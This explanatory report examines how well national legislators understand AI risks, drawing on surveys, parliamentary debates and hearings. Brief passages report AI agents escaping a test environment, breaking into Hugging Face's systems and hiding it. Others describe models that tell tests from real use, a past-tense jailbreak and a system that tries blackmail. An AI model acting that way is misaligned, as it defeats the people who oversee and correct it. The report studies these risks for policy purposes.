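# What National Legislators Know About AI Safety Risks and How They Get Technical Advice

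## What legislators have to judge, and what counts as understanding it

National legislators, the members of a country's parliament or congress, write the rules that companies and public bodies must follow when they build or use artificial intelligence (AI). Few of them have technical training. AI was a niche interest in 2017, when two members of the US Congress founded a group to study it. By 2026 it was a regular subject of bills, hearings and votes. It is hard to establish how well members understood the dangers when they acted, partly because people use "understanding" to mean quite different things, and partly because a legislator can make a poor decision for reasons other than ignorance.

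### A legislator's job

*Parliaments and Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 guidance note from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), lists three tasks for parliaments: legislating, holding governments to account and representing citizens. Most of the detailed work happens in committees, small groups of members who go through bills in one field and question ministers and outside witnesses. Members also vote on matters outside their committees' fields, usually on their party's advice, without having taken part in that detailed work. A member who knows hospital funding well may have to vote on farm subsidies, an extradition treaty and AI in the same week.

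Members of the US House of Representatives have more help than most national legislators. Under the U.S. Code's *Employees of Members of House of Representatives* (2023), each may employ up to 18 permanent staff and four others, such as interns and part-timers. But the House Office of Inspector General's *Feasibility of adjusting statutory limit on number of employees of member office* (2021) estimates that about seven of a member's staff work in the home district, and many of those are caseworkers who help constituents. That leaves a full office about eleven permanent staff for the press, scheduling and every subject on which Congress legislates.

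### The risks at issue

Rough (2026) warned British MPs in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, that researchers disagree about what the risks of AI are and how likely each one is. Four kinds of risk recur in legislators' work: misuse, accident, loss of control and foreign political influence.

Misuse means using AI to do harm on purpose. Biological weapons are the most serious example. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make such a weapon, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by more than 100 experts (Bengio et al., 2026).

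In an accident, an AI system fails without anyone intending harm. In October 2025 a safety group in Birmingham, England, acting on police advice, barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match in the city. Some of the key police claims about the supporters' earlier conduct in Amsterdam came from a query to Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and were wrong. Senior officers repeated them to the safety group and then to Parliament. In *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), MPs on the Home Affairs Committee blamed the police for failing to make basic checks and for confirmation bias, so the AI's error reinforced a conclusion officers already leaned towards.

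Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. The House of Lords Library, in a briefing for a debate in January 2026, described two forms. In the passive form, people stop supervising systems whose decisions are too fast or too complex to follow. In the active form, a system undermines its supervisors because someone designed it to or because training gave it goals that its developers did not intend. Experts disagreed about whether and when active loss of control would become a serious danger, and in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the abilities for it. That summer, as Rough recounts, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) running on an OpenAI model escaped from their test environment during an internal evaluation and got online. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a machine-learning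 company, and tried to hide what they had done. This was a partial example at most, since full loss of control leaves no clear way to regain it, but it was serious enough for the British government to announce a new capability for responding to incidents with AI agents.

Foreign political influence is an attempt by a foreign state, or someone acting for it, to change another country's politics, openly or covertly. An intelligence service might have a language model write posts for hundreds of invented voters in one closely fought constituency. Legislators have a personal stake in this risk that they lack in others, because the target may be their own seat or opinion. Bengio and colleagues found that, in experiments, AI-written material could change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing. They also found that real-world manipulation with AI was documented but not yet widespread.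 These findings cover manipulation by anyone, not just foreign states.

### Why outsiders find AI hard to judge

Programmers write ordinary software as a list of instructions that an inspector can read. To make a modern AI model, developers instead set up a network of simple connected units and feed it enormous amounts of text, images or sound. Each time the network makes a mistake, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strength of the connections, and after billions or trillions of examples the network produces useful answers. Nobody has written down the rules it follows, so a committee has no instructions to read.

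Even developers cannot read what a model has learned from the billions or trillions of numbers that store it, and researchers often cannot trace how a given question leads to a given answer, so people call such a model a "black box". Developers can test a model instead, but Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between results before release and behaviour afterwards. Some models can tell a test from real use, and users have got round safeguards by putting a harmful request into the past tense. Computer scientists cannot yet show that an AI model meets a numerical standard of reliability, as engineers in mature safety-critical industries often can for their systems.

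Outsiders also know less about AI models than the companies that develop them. Developers know what data they used, which safety problems arose and how a model did on internal tests, and they keep much of this private. Their in-house models are often more capable than the ones they sell. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so an independent laboratory can hardly repeat the work to check it.

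The best AI systems improve from month to month, while a major law takes years. Some rules impose extra duties on models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since learned to improve a model's performance by giving it more computing power while it answers, which these thresholds don't count. A threshold can therefore become outdated even if the legislators who voted for it understood the technology well at the time.

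### Four meanings of "understanding"

The least demanding kind of understanding is awareness, which means only that the legislator has heard of a risk. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer, put down the question for the Lords debate of January 2026, quoting a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, about AI systems that might evade human control. Asking such a question shows that a legislator is aware of a risk, but not whether they could explain how the evasion would happen.

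Self-rated knowledge is how well informed people say they are, and tested knowledge is what they get right on factual questions. A fair test question would be whether a developer can recall an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter) after people have downloaded it, since the undisputed answer is no. Experts disagree about whether people will lose control of AI within twenty years, so that would not be a fair question. On much of AI safety, a test can measure at most whether a legislator knows that the matter is in dispute.

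In the remaining, practical sense, understanding means knowing whom to ask and what to doubt. Nextgov's *Congressional AI Caucus Wants to Separate Fact From Fiction* (2017) reported that a senior vice president of IBM's Watson division spoke to members of Congress at the AI caucus's first briefing in June 2017. An IBM executive can teach legislators a lot about AI but also has a commercial interest in it, so a member with this kind of understanding would have listened and then looked for a second opinion.

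A legislator can have one of these without the others. The clearest figures come from late 2011, when interviewers asked 97 British MPs for the probability of getting two heads from two spins of a coin. The answer is 25%. Masters's *Behind the numbers* reports that 40% of the MPs gave it, with a margin of roughly ten points either way, and the Royal Statistical Society's *New RSS survey tests statistical skills of MPs* reports that 45% chose 50%. Yet about three quarters said they felt confident with numbers, according to *What is the chance of an MP being wrong?*, a post on an Oxford University ethics blog. If 75% felt confident and 60% did not give the right answer, at least 35% were in both groups.

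The society commissioned a second survey, of 101 MPs, in the winter of 2021–22, and 52% got the coin question right. Another question, more relevant to AI, gave MPs the false-positive rate of a test for a virus and asked how likely someone with a positive result was to be infected. Working that out also requires knowing how common the virus is and how often the test misses it, but only 16% of the MPs chose "not enough information to know". Legislators need the same ability to notice what a seemingly conclusive figure leaves out when a company presents its own safety tests. The surveys used small samples from one parliament and measured numeracy, so they show that national legislators can be confident without being knowledgeable, but not how far this is true of AI.

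In the football affair, by contrast, MPs doubted the right thing without showing any technical knowledge. The Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records that on 6 January 2026 Paul Kohler, a Liberal Democrat, asked the chief constable of West Midlands Police whether he still maintained that no AI tools had played a part. "We do not use AI," the chief constable replied, adding that an officer had searched on Google. The chair, Dame Karen Bradley, immediately asked whether that meant Google's AI function. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reported that the chief constable later admitted in a letter to MPs that Copilot had produced a false claim in the police material. Bradley had named the wrong product, but she was right to suspect AI. To ask her question, she needed to know that AI is now built into everyday search tools and that a witness may not know what his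 own staff have used, but not how a neural network works.

### When ignorance explains a decision

John Delaney, the Maryland Democrat who co-founded the congressional group, warned in a 2017 opinion article for The Hill that a "factual vacuum" could lead Congress to pass laws that were irrelevant at best and extreme at worst. Many people have since made the same claim about particular votes. For the claim to hold in a given case, three things must be true:

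1. The legislator held a false belief, or lacked a true one, that bore on the decision.
2. The response depended on that belief or that gap.
3. Correcting it would have changed the response.

The last condition is the hardest to meet, because a belief can be part of someone's reasoning without deciding the outcome. A senator might oppose mandatory testing partly because he mistakenly believes that engineers can read a model's rules from its code, and partly because his party opposes all new regulation. His vote may well stay the same after the mistake is corrected.

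Party loyalty is therefore one alternative to ignorance as an explanation, as are lobbying, pressure from constituents and lack of time. These can also contribute to ignorance, since a lobbyist may have supplied a false belief and the legislator may not have had time to correct it. The test is whether better information alone, with the other pressures still in place, would have changed the legislator's response. An experiment that informs a random selection of legislators can measure this directly. A legislator's own later account is much weaker evidence.

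Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, gave one such account. On 22 May 2025 she voted for President Trump's main tax and spending bill, which contained a clause to stop US states from regulating AI for ten years. Twelve days later she wrote that she had not known about the clause and "would have voted NO if I had known this was in there". According to MeriTalk, she told a hearing that she had thought she was voting on taxes, energy and border security.

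Greene's claim that she did not know about the provision is plausible. The bill ran to 1,037 pages, and members had eight hours overnight to read the final version, or about 130 pages an hour, according to The New York Times' *After Muscling Their Bill Through the House, Some Republicans Have Regrets* (2025). But Brendan Boyle, a Democrat, said he had raised the provision during the debate, and the newspaper's reporter described the size of the bill as a politically expedient excuse. Greene's account is also about her knowledge of the bill, so it does not show how well she understood AI.

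The rest of the claim is less certain. PolitiFact described the House vote as a party-line one, and Trump had pressed hard for the bill. It passed by a single vote, so Greene could have defeated it by voting no, but that would have meant defeating her own president's agenda over one clause. By the time she spoke up, opposing the clause had also become easier, since hundreds of state leaders were criticising it. On 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to strip it from the bill, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). That vote supports the ignorance explanation, because senators had had weeks of public argument to learn from, but it also supports the party explanation, because they could reject the clause without rejecting the bill. Greene's case therefore meets the first condition, largely on her word, and leaves the other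 two open.

### From the first caucus to late 2026

Any claim about what legislators knew needs a date, because both the technology and their attention to it changed so much within a decade.

- **2017.** Delaney and Pete Olson, a Texas Republican, launched the congressional AI Caucus in May. A caucus is an informal group of members with a shared interest, and this one aimed to inform policymakers by bringing in experts, according to the Office of Congressman John K. Delaney's *Delaney Launches Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence (AI) Caucus for 115th Congress*. In December its two chairs and three senators proposed a federal advisory committee on AI, in a bill that the Office of Senator Maria Cantwell's *Cantwell, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Bill* (2017) announced.
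- **2022.** OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November, and for the first time most legislators could try a capable AI system for themselves.
- **2023.** Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit in November and founded an institute to test advanced models. The governments present signed a declaration that named both misuse and problems of control.
- **2024.** The European Parliament approved the EU's AI Act in March, and the Act came into force in August. In October an assembly of the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the world body of national parliaments, unanimously adopted a resolution on AI and democracy.
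- **2025.** The US House passed the ban on state AI laws in May and the Senate removed it in July. The EU issued a code of practice for general-purpose models.
- **2026.** A committee of the Inter-Parliamentary Union called for "urgent, informed and sustained" work by parliaments in the IPU's *Advancing parliamentary action on artificial intelligence* (2026), a motion of April. The British Parliament gave ministers power to make some AI safety regulations, which they had not used by mid-October. In between came the summer's incidents with AI agents.

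The period before recent policy therefore runs from May 2017 to the end of 2024, before the laws and bills of 2025 and 2026. For members of the European Parliament, it ends with their vote in March 2024. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 divides the period in two. Legislators who knew about AI before the release had usually sought the subject out, and a survey or speech from 2026 is poor evidence of what the same legislator knew back then.

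## Surveys of how much legislators say they know

Pollsters, academics and journalists surveyed legislators about AI several times between late 2021 and mid-2023, before most AI laws existed. They asked legislators how informed they felt, how worried they were and what they wanted done. They did not test what the legislators knew, so the answers show confidence and opinion but are only indirect evidence of knowledge.

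### British MPs in May 2023

In May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release, YouGov surveyed 108 British MPs online for Appraise, a new network for people who work in AI policy and advocacy. According to Appraise's *What do MPs think of AI?* (2023), 44% of the MPs felt optimistic about AI, but only 23% felt that they understood its implications for citizens and society.

In YouGov's survey of 108 MPs, 23% claimed to understand what AI would mean for the people they represented. For a random sample, the usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 7.9 percentage points when the share p is 0.23 and the sample size n is 108. But the House of Commons has only 650 members, so YouGov had reached a sixth of them, and the uncertainty concerns only the other 542. Multiplying by √((650 − 108)/(650 − 1)), or 0.91, allows for this and lowers the margin to about 7.3 points. The true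 share was therefore probably between 16% and 30%, or roughly 100 to 200 MPs. Even at 30%, seven in ten MPs would not have claimed to understand AI's effects on their constituents.

The formula assumes a random sample, but MPs choose whether to answer a pollster's questionnaire. The pollster then tries to make the result resemble the House by weighting the answers. *Deliberative Democracy Polling* (Savanta, 2026), a poll of 100 MPs on another subject, weighted them by party, region, age, length of service and the marginality of the member's seat. Weights like these cannot correct for an interest in technology. If MPs who were interested in the subject were more likely to answer YouGov, even 23% is too high.

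The MPs had even less confidence in regulators than in their own understanding of AI. The government planned to have existing regulators oversee AI, each in its own field. Information Age's *Just 6% of MPs confident in UK regulators to monitor AI* reports that 6% of the MPs believed these regulators had the skills to do so, while 69% had no confidence in them. Only 23% felt they understood AI's implications, so at least 46% doubted the regulators' expertise without claiming to understand those implications themselves. An MP can notice that a regulator employs few engineers without having technical knowledge, but an MP who simply distrusted regulators would have given the same answer.

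Verdict reported little difference between the two main parties, with 7% of Conservative MPs and 6% of Labour MPs trusting the regulators' expertise. Labour held about three in ten seats, so a representative sample would have contained about 33 Labour MPs, and 6% of 33 is two people. The poll is too small for such comparisons, but it is large enough to show that MPs leaned towards caution. In the roll-out of AI, 60% put safety first and 14% put growth and innovation first, while 45% thought the technology was developing too quickly and 22% disagreed.

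Carter's *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do — And Not Do?*, published in August 2023, almost certainly reports the same Appraise survey as Carter's June article, *Only 6% of MPs Confident in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI*, although it appears to describe a second one. Both articles say that 44% of MPs were more optimistic than pessimistic and 27% were more pessimistic than optimistic. Appraise also lists only one survey of MPs among its work up to February 2025. The July 2024 general election replaced more than half of the House, so the figures describe the previous parliament.

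In the August figures, 67% of MPs were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content, and 46% with AI that decides credit scores and insurance premiums. They were split over AI that moderates harmful content, with 38% uncomfortable, 30% comfortable, and 32% neither or unsure. On filtering email for spam and fraud, 57% were comfortable and 26% neither or unsure, leaving about 17% uncomfortable. Email services, including the MPs' own, had used machine learning to catch spam for about twenty years. Some of the 17% may not have known this, but others may have known and worried about losing constituents' messages, so the answer is at best weak evidence of a knowledge gap.

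### State legislators before ChatGPT

Some of the best evidence from before ChatGPT comes from state rather than national legislators. In December 2021, the political scientists Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 US state legislators, inviting them to take a survey on state AI policy. They published the results in 2026 in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, along with case studies of state AI bills. They received replies from 129 legislative offices in 44 states. Some replies may have come from aides, since the survey was open to staff as well as members.

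The survey asked, "How much have you heard about artificial intelligence (AI) before today?", with four options from "nothing at all" to "a lot". The researchers published the question but not the responses, which would measure only awareness.

Their published results concern opinions. When asked to choose, 65% preferred to start regulating AI immediately rather than wait, with no significant difference between the parties. AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern for 73%, including 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans, who rejected the view that those risks would "not be too difficult to address". Nearly all respondents (96%) wanted AI to be carefully managed, though that position is hard to oppose.

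Before asking its questions, the survey gave respondents a short definition of AI and four examples of important issues: self-driving vehicles, facial recognition, social media algorithms and industrial robots. The examples did not include biological weapons or loss of control. A legislator who called the risks a major concern was probably thinking of biased facial recognition or lost privacy, so the 73% does not show that state legislators were worried about AI catastrophes in 2021.

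The choice about timing was also flawed, because the option for waiting read "It is too soon to regulate AI; we don't know enough about it yet." A legislator who felt uninformed but still wanted rules had no suitable answer, so the share who did not choose immediate regulation, about 35%, does not measure how many felt uninformed.

The parties agreed less on some specific questions. Formal regulation had the support of 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans. More Democrats than Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits for police use of AI (51% and 18%) and autonomous weapons (65% and 29%). The parties were closer on self-driving cars (28% and 31%), where neither had a traditional position. Legislators may have relied on their party's existing views on policing and defence instead of knowledge about the technology. But people who know a subject equally well can also weigh its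 risks differently, and the survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The researchers also asked legislators to rank seven groups by how important it was for policymakers to listen to them. Republicans ranked private companies a standard deviation higher than Democrats did, while Democrats gave more weight to academics, the federal government and international bodies. But both parties, on average, ranked academics second for ethical and social questions and third for national security and economic competitiveness. These rankings reflect whom legislators think policymakers should listen to, which may differ from whom policymakers meet.

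About 2% of the people invited took part, a rate the researchers call typical. With 129 replies, the sampling error on the 65% who wanted immediate regulation is about eight points either way, but self-selection is a greater worry. If legislators who wanted immediate regulation were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, at 2.4% against 1.2%, the 84 replies in favour would have come from about 3,540 legislators and the other 45 from about 3,810. Only 48% of all state legislators would then have wanted immediate regulation, compared with 65% of those who replied.

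Jacobson and colleagues compared their sample with the full membership of state legislatures. The two were similar in gender, length of service and the split between chambers, but 65% of the sample was Republican, compared with 54% of all state legislators. The parties answered the question about ethical risks so similarly that correcting for this imbalance changes the result by less than a point. The same correction can't be made for interest in AI, because nobody knows how interested the other 7,226 legislators were. The invitation named the subject, which would have attracted people who already cared about it, and it went out as a follow-up to an earlier email study on AI policy. No one replied from California, where many leading AI companies have their headquarters. The survey's findings of 65% and 73% are therefore safest read as describing legislators with some prior interest in AI.

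### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of local rather than national officials, one before ChatGPT's release and one after. CivicPulse, a non-profit that polls officials, randomly sampled elected officials from counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. It collected 524 complete responses in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023.

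The officials reported whether they would feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI in their current position. Across both years combined, 52% said they would not and 30% said they would, according to the paper's summary, though its results section gives the first figure as 54%. Most (57%) also thought their local government was unlikely to face decisions about AI in the next few years. That is a sensible reason for a busy official not to study AI, and it makes the lack of confidence less surprising.

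Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023. It rose more among Republicans (43% to 68%) than among Democrats (75% to 84%). The margin of error on the overall 18-point rise is about six points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Hatz and colleagues found no significant change between the two years in what officials expected AI to do to jobs, surveillance, democracy and the other areas they asked about. However, the share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. The increased support for regulation therefore looks more like a change of mood than a result of learning about specific dangers, although different people answered each year, so the surveys can't show how any individual's views changed.

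"Don't know" answers were most common on questions about international conflict. When asked how AI would affect such conflicts between 2025 and 2050, 26% of the officials did not know, and 24% did not know how it would affect the probability of war between great powers. By contrast, 69% predicted more misinformation and 53% predicted a weaker American democracy. The officials thus had firmer expectations about AI's effects on domestic public life than about its effects on relations between states. The survey had no question on foreign political influence, which involves both.

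A "don't know" answer doesn't always show ignorance. Nobody can say with much confidence how AI will affect wars in the 2040s, and the researchers point out that such forecasts are difficult even for experts. The 26% who answered "don't know" may have understood the problem better than some of those who gave an answer.

The researchers also warn against applying their results to state or federal politicians. A township supervisor who expects never to vote on AI has less reason to read about it than a US senator with an AI bill in committee. Members of Congress also have more staff to brief them. The share of members who felt uninformed might have been lower than 52%, but the local figures don't show how much lower.

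### Congress, Canada and Zambia

In April 2023, a Fox News reporter asked several members of Congress to rate their understanding of AI from one to ten (Raasch, 2023). Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, chose about 1.5, and Representative Nancy Mace, also a Republican, chose eight or nine. Ted Lieu, a Democrat with a computer science degree, and Don Bacon, a Republican who had read a couple of books on AI, both chose about five. Mark Takano, a Democrat, said five or six. Jared Moskowitz, another Democrat, gave no rating but doubted that Congress had a single AI expert. Five people who agreed to an interview cannot represent 535 members, but their ratings varied widely, and everyone Raasch interviewed thought Congress needed to learn more.

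Officials of Canada's House of Commons consulted the parties and found that technical competence varied within each of them. One of the members' main requests was basic training focused on risk and protection, according to the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Building AI literacy in parliaments* (2026), a record of an April 2026 webinar. Canadian MPs do use AI. *MPs split on whether AI should be used in House of Commons* (Ritchie and Baxter, 2026) cites an analysis by The Economist in which a detection tool flagged as much as 20% of what members said on the floor as AI-generated. Some MPs denied using AI for their statements, and others called it useful for research. However, use is a poor measure of understanding, because a member can have a chatbot draft a speech without knowing how it goes wrong.

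The same webinar included a survey from Zambia, where the National Assembly sent a questionnaire to all its members and staff before designing a training programme. Of those who replied, 59% said they understood the ethical considerations around AI and 47% the privacy concerns, while 92% called for continuous training. The assessment also found widespread misconceptions about AI, which suggests that some of those who claimed to understand it were mistaken.

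The Inter-Parliamentary Union gives neither the number of replies to the Zambian survey nor a separate result for MPs, so the people who held the misconceptions may have been clerks rather than legislators. It also does not describe the misconceptions. The outside team that helped run the survey later delivered the training, so it stood to gain from finding a need for it. Figures from France and Austria presented at the same event covered only staff. In France, 41% of the National Assembly's administrative staff used AI tools in 2025, and in Austria more than two thirds of the parliament's staff had completed basic training.

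### What a self-rating can show

These percentages cannot be used to rank Zambians, British MPs and American local officials by how much they know about AI, because the survey questions were too different. YouGov asked about AI's implications for citizens and society, CivicPulse asked about readiness to make decisions, and Raasch left "understanding" undefined. An MP might have a good idea of what deepfakes could do to an election and still feel unready to vote on how companies should test their models.

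Legislators who answer the same question may not use the same scale. Lieu had a degree in computer science and Bacon had read a couple of books, yet both rated themselves at about five. People trained in a subject have a better idea of how much there is to know, so they may rate themselves more harshly. One person's ratings can also become harsher as they learn more. A legislator who felt well informed in 2021 after reading a few articles about self-driving cars might have felt lost in 2023 after a serious briefing on language models. Self-rated knowledge could therefore fall between two surveys because legislators had learned more.

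Politicians also have reputations to protect, particularly when a reporter will print their names. A member who wants a seat on a technology committee has a motive to sound knowledgeable. Politicians seldom gain much by admitting ignorance, so such admissions deserve somewhat more trust than claims of knowledge. The answers of the 77% of British MPs who did not claim to understand AI's implications are therefore more informative than those of the 23% who did. But in spring 2023 even experts were admitting that AI bewildered them, so politicians risked little by being modest, which limits this argument.

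Self-ratings are most useful for showing whether legislators feel they need help. A legislator who rates herself 1.5 out of ten is likely to seek advice, or at least accept it, while one who rates herself nine may see no reason to. The ratings don't measure whether that confidence is justified, and many MPs who felt confident with numbers got the Royal Statistical Society's coin question wrong. Journalists can easily miss the difference between feeling informed and being informed. Information Age reported that 23% of MPs "understand the full implications of the technology", but YouGov had established only that they felt they did.

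Politicians are not the only people who report low confidence in their knowledge of AI. *Artificial Intelligence across Europe* (2023), a survey of the European public, also found low self-assessed knowledge alongside a very positive attitude to AI, much as among the British MPs. Asking other people to rate politicians does not solve the problem of measuring what politicians know. According to Hale's *'The next few months and years will be pivotal'*, the consultancy Teneo polled British technology workers and found that most were unsure whether MPs understood what AI does. Those workers know more about AI than most people, but probably few have watched a committee of MPs work on it, so the poll mainly measures Parliament's reputation.

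### A test that nobody seems to have set

No published study appears to have tested legislators' factual knowledge of AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a survey that asked members of the public three factual questions, to which the correct answers were face recognition, the AI company Anthropic, and deepfakes. The researchers classed people as having high knowledge only if they got all three right. This is a reasonable way to find out who follows the news, but better questions for legislators would bear on decisions they have to make, like the one about recalling open-weight models.

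A short anonymous test of legislators is evidently possible, since around 100 British MPs answered the Royal Statistical Society's questions on each of two occasions, despite the risk of embarrassing headlines about Parliament.

The most useful design would ask the same legislators to rate their knowledge and then test it. Researchers could then count those who were confident and wrong, who may be of most concern because they see the least reason to ask for advice. A poll the size of Appraise's would be too small to do this well, because it included only about 25 MPs who felt they understood AI's implications. If half of them had failed a test, the margin of error would have been about 18 points, so the true failure rate among confident MPs could have been between a third and two thirds.

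## What legislators' speeches, questions and hearings show

Parliaments publish word-for-word records of what their members say, and these cover years when nobody surveyed members about AI. Researchers count how often a term appears in the records, sort statements by theme, or compare what members said with what experts knew at the time. Only the comparison comes close to testing knowledge, because it can show whether a legislator's statement, such as an explanation of how an AI model learns, was correct.

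A legislator's correct explanation may be someone else's work, because staff write many opening statements and outside groups supply briefings and drafts. Lord Fairfax, who opened the House of Lords debate of January 2026, thanked the campaign group ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech, according to Hansard (2026), the official record of the British Parliament. Other speakers may have had similar help without mentioning it. A member's reaction to an unexpected answer is better evidence of what the member knows, since nobody can draft it in advance.

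A legislator's silence on AI is even harder to interpret. Most speakers in that debate had about three minutes, and the US representatives at the hearing described below had five minutes each to question a whole panel. A member who knows a great deal about AI may sit on the agriculture committee and have no reason to mention it.

### Counting mentions of AI

Parliaments began discussing AI much more often before most AI laws existed. *Legislatures and Legislation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2025) compiles figures from Stanford University's AI Index. In 75 countries and territories, 1,889 parliamentary proceedings contained the phrase "artificial intelligence" in 2024, more than nine times as many as in 2016. In the US Congress, committee reports mentioned AI 136 times in 2023–24, up 84% from about 74 in the previous two years.

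Laws came more slowly. Members of Congress proposed 221 AI bills in 2024 but passed very few. Of 114 countries surveyed, 39 passed at least one AI-related law between 2016 and 2024.

These figures are good evidence of awareness. But 1,889 proceedings across 75 parliaments average only about 25 each in a year, and a passing remark about factory robots counts the same as a day of testimony on loss of control.

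### Members of the European Parliament in 2021

Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) discussed AI at length before voting on the AI Act in March 2024. A special committee on AI held 30 hearings between September 2020 and March 2022. *Navigating the AI frontier* (Chiappetta, 2023) examined two of them, one on data and one on bias, in which 24 MEPs questioned experts. It used critical discourse analysis, which studies how speakers' words frame an issue and whose interests that framing serves. The study sorted 42 statements by these MEPs under the themes of risk, bias and regulation.

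Several MEPs had a good grasp of how AI systems become biased. Maria-Manuel Leitão-Marques, from the centre-left group, said that training data may represent some people poorly, and that racism and sexism can persist even when the data represent everyone. Pilar del Castillo Vera, from the centre-right, said that a system could pass rigorous tests and still give biased results in use. Pernando Barrena Arza, from the Left, knew that Austria had scored jobseekers on their employment prospects, and that the Netherlands had used algorithms to penalise people it thought likely to commit benefit fraud, mainly in poorer neighbourhoods.

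Kosma Złotowski, a conservative, asked whether a decision based on objective, well-structured data could still be discriminatory. It can, because a model trained on accurate records of past discrimination can repeat it. He also suggested that overriding such decisions might mean manipulating the technology to suit a political view. Whether it would is partly a question of values, so more technical knowledge would not settle it.

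Chiappetta concluded that MEPs' understanding was limited, partly because some of them regarded AI as sentient. The evidence that they did is thin. Gilles Lebreton, from the far-right group, asked whether AI could now create "its own selection criteria" and therefore its own biases. Machine learning works roughly like that, since a model derives its criteria from data, and these may include some that nobody chose. Chiappetta's own introduction mentions the potential for "self-generated biases". A better example of a mistake is Adriana Maldonado López's confidence that AI systems could correct their own biases. A system will usually keep a bias until its developers notice it and change the data or the training.

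The MEPs wanted people to supervise "high-risk" systems, those that directly affect someone's life or rights. Elena Kountoura, from the Left, called for a duty to report, explain or justify decisions made by algorithms. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, asked whether only humans should make some decisions. The MEPs had not agreed whether the designer, the operator or the regulator should be responsible for a system's mistakes, and they had not defined a "fair" outcome. Chiappetta thought this might reflect either conflicting views or a lack of awareness. Conflicting views are enough to explain it, because statisticians have shown that several common definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once except in special cases.

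Chiappetta also warned that party positions shape what MEPs ask, so their questions may not reflect what they know or believe. The MEPs belonged to a specialist committee and were probably better informed than their colleagues. The hearings were about bias and data, so they provide little evidence of whether MEPs understood loss of control or AI-assisted weapons.

### Scoring every member of Congress

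An analysis published online in January 2026 was meant to cover the whole US Congress. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, searched the web for every member's public statements on AI. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then scored each member on three scales. These measured how concerned the member was that AI might threaten humanity's survival, how much they focused on competition with China, and how seriously they took artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the full range of intellectual tasks.

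Claude found no substantial quotes from 151 of the 535 members of Congress (28%). The author listed 21 members who took AGI seriously: ten Democrats, ten Republicans and the independent Bernie Sanders. They make up 4% of Congress, or 5.5% of the 384 members with usable quotes. Seven of the 21, six of them Republicans, were only or mainly worried about losing a race to China. The other 14 showed at least some concern about safety, and ten of them were Democrats or Sanders. Most members of both parties who talked about AI had relations with China in mind.

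The quotes behind the list vary greatly in strength as evidence. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, compared the development of AI with evolution and noted that many living things have evolved to deceive. This is an argument about how training might produce a deceptive system, and he could be questioned on it. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, is listed for saying that AI will probably be among the century's most consequential technologies, a claim that many people who doubt AGI is near would also accept. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, is listed largely because of one question she asked at a hearing.

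The scale for AGI also measures agreement with a view more than it measures knowledge. A member who had studied the subject and concluded that AGI was far off could score lower than one who had only repeated an alarming headline. On the China scale, zero meant that China played no part in a member's views, 50 that it was one motive among others and 100 that it was the only one. A single mention of China could earn the same 50 as a speech largely devoted to it, so the scores may overstate the "fixation" on China that the author saw in both parties.

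The author checked every quote in the published summary and found few errors in the wider collection, but called the scores noisy. A more reliable test would have been to have several people score a sample of members without seeing GPT-4o's results. Until someone does that, the list is more useful for finding members' statements than for ranking members. The 151 members are also best understood as people whose views a web search did not find, since there is much more online about a senior committee chair than about a newcomer.

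### Members with technical training

Three of the 14 members who showed concern about safety had relevant training. Foster, a physicist, first programmed neural networks in the 1990s at Fermilab, a US particle physics laboratory. Ted Lieu, who gave himself about five out of ten in 2023, has a computer science degree. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, enrolled in a master's programme in machine learning and was still studying at 75. He argued that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction was too high to ignore.

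The author took this as a sign that people who know the technology fear it. But Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a master's degree in AI, is not on the list. So few members have training that one exception matters, and members who already worried about AI may have been more likely to study it, as Beyer did. Training does seem to help members give their own reasons. Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a Florida Democrat, based her concern on what the technology's creators had said, whereas Foster could explain a mechanism.

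### A House hearing on AGI

The most revealing American exchanges took place on 25 June 2025, at a hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), shows 14 members questioning three witnesses in the 100-minute hearing: Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group; and Thomas Mahnken, a defence strategist. The AI newsletter Transformer, in *Washington is waking up to AGI*, described the questions as coming from people who "seem to actually understand the technology".

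Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, correctly explained that programmers no longer write each rule a system follows. He added that the system writes its rules to fit the question it has to answer. This blurs the distinction between training and use, since a model does most of its learning before anyone uses it. Moran then asked about AI that carries out its own research and development. Clark replied that nobody would want a system to design its successor if it occasionally tries blackmail.

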